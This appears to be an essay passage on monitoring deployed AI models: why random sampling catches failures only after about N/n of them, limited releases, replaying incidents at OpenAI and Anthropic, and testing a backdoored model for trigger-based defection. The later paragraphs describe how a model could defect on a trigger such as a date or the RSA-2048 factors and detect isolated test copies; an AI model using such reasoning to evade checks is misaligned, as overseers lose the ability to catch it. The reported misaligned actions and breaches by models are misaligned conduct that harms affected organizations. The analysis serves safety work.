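Counting failures in a sample of live traffic is not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the model answers N requests a day and the developer can run C on only n of them, chosen at random. Each failure has an n/N chance of being in the sample, so on average N/n failures happen by the time C catches one. With a billion requests and a million checks a day, that is 1,000 failures, which a developer might tolerate if they were wrong answers about sums but not if they were catastrophes. This number doesn't depend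 on the failure rate, because a rarer failure takes longer to catch but also happens less often in the meantime.

A limited release reduces N. If the release is small enough for the developer to check everything, N/n is 1 and C catches the first failure, although possibly too late to stop it. Looking for warning signs also helps. But if 100 detectable near misses occur for every catastrophe, the developer in the example would still expect about 10 catastrophes before the sample contained its first near miss. Avoiding the first catastrophe would require more checks or an estimate that doesn't depend on seeing a failure.

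OpenAI followed a similar approach with its long-running model, which it had released only for limited, monitored internal use. After the failures, it paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and it judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran, so nobody can calculate a bound from this result, and the replays covered only situations that had already caused trouble.

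Collecting fresh data also does little good until somebody examines it. The incidents at Anthropic began in April 2026, but Anthropic did not start its review until July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models. It identified all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Because it had stored the records, Anthropic could count a kind of failure that it had not been looking for when it ran the tests.

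Fresh data could even help against a planned defection. In January 2032, a developer could briefly withhold new documents from the released model and run an isolated copy on them first. The dates, names and prices would be genuine, so a model that checks only the year would defect in isolation. A developer who thought of it could do the same with the factors of RSA-2048 as soon as somebody published them.

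A more careful model might also require evidence that its actions were affecting the outside world, which an isolated copy would not receive. An estimate made from this week's requests cannot cover a trigger that first appears next week. The factors of RSA-2048, for example, could become public within a day, with no near misses beforehand for the developer to notice.
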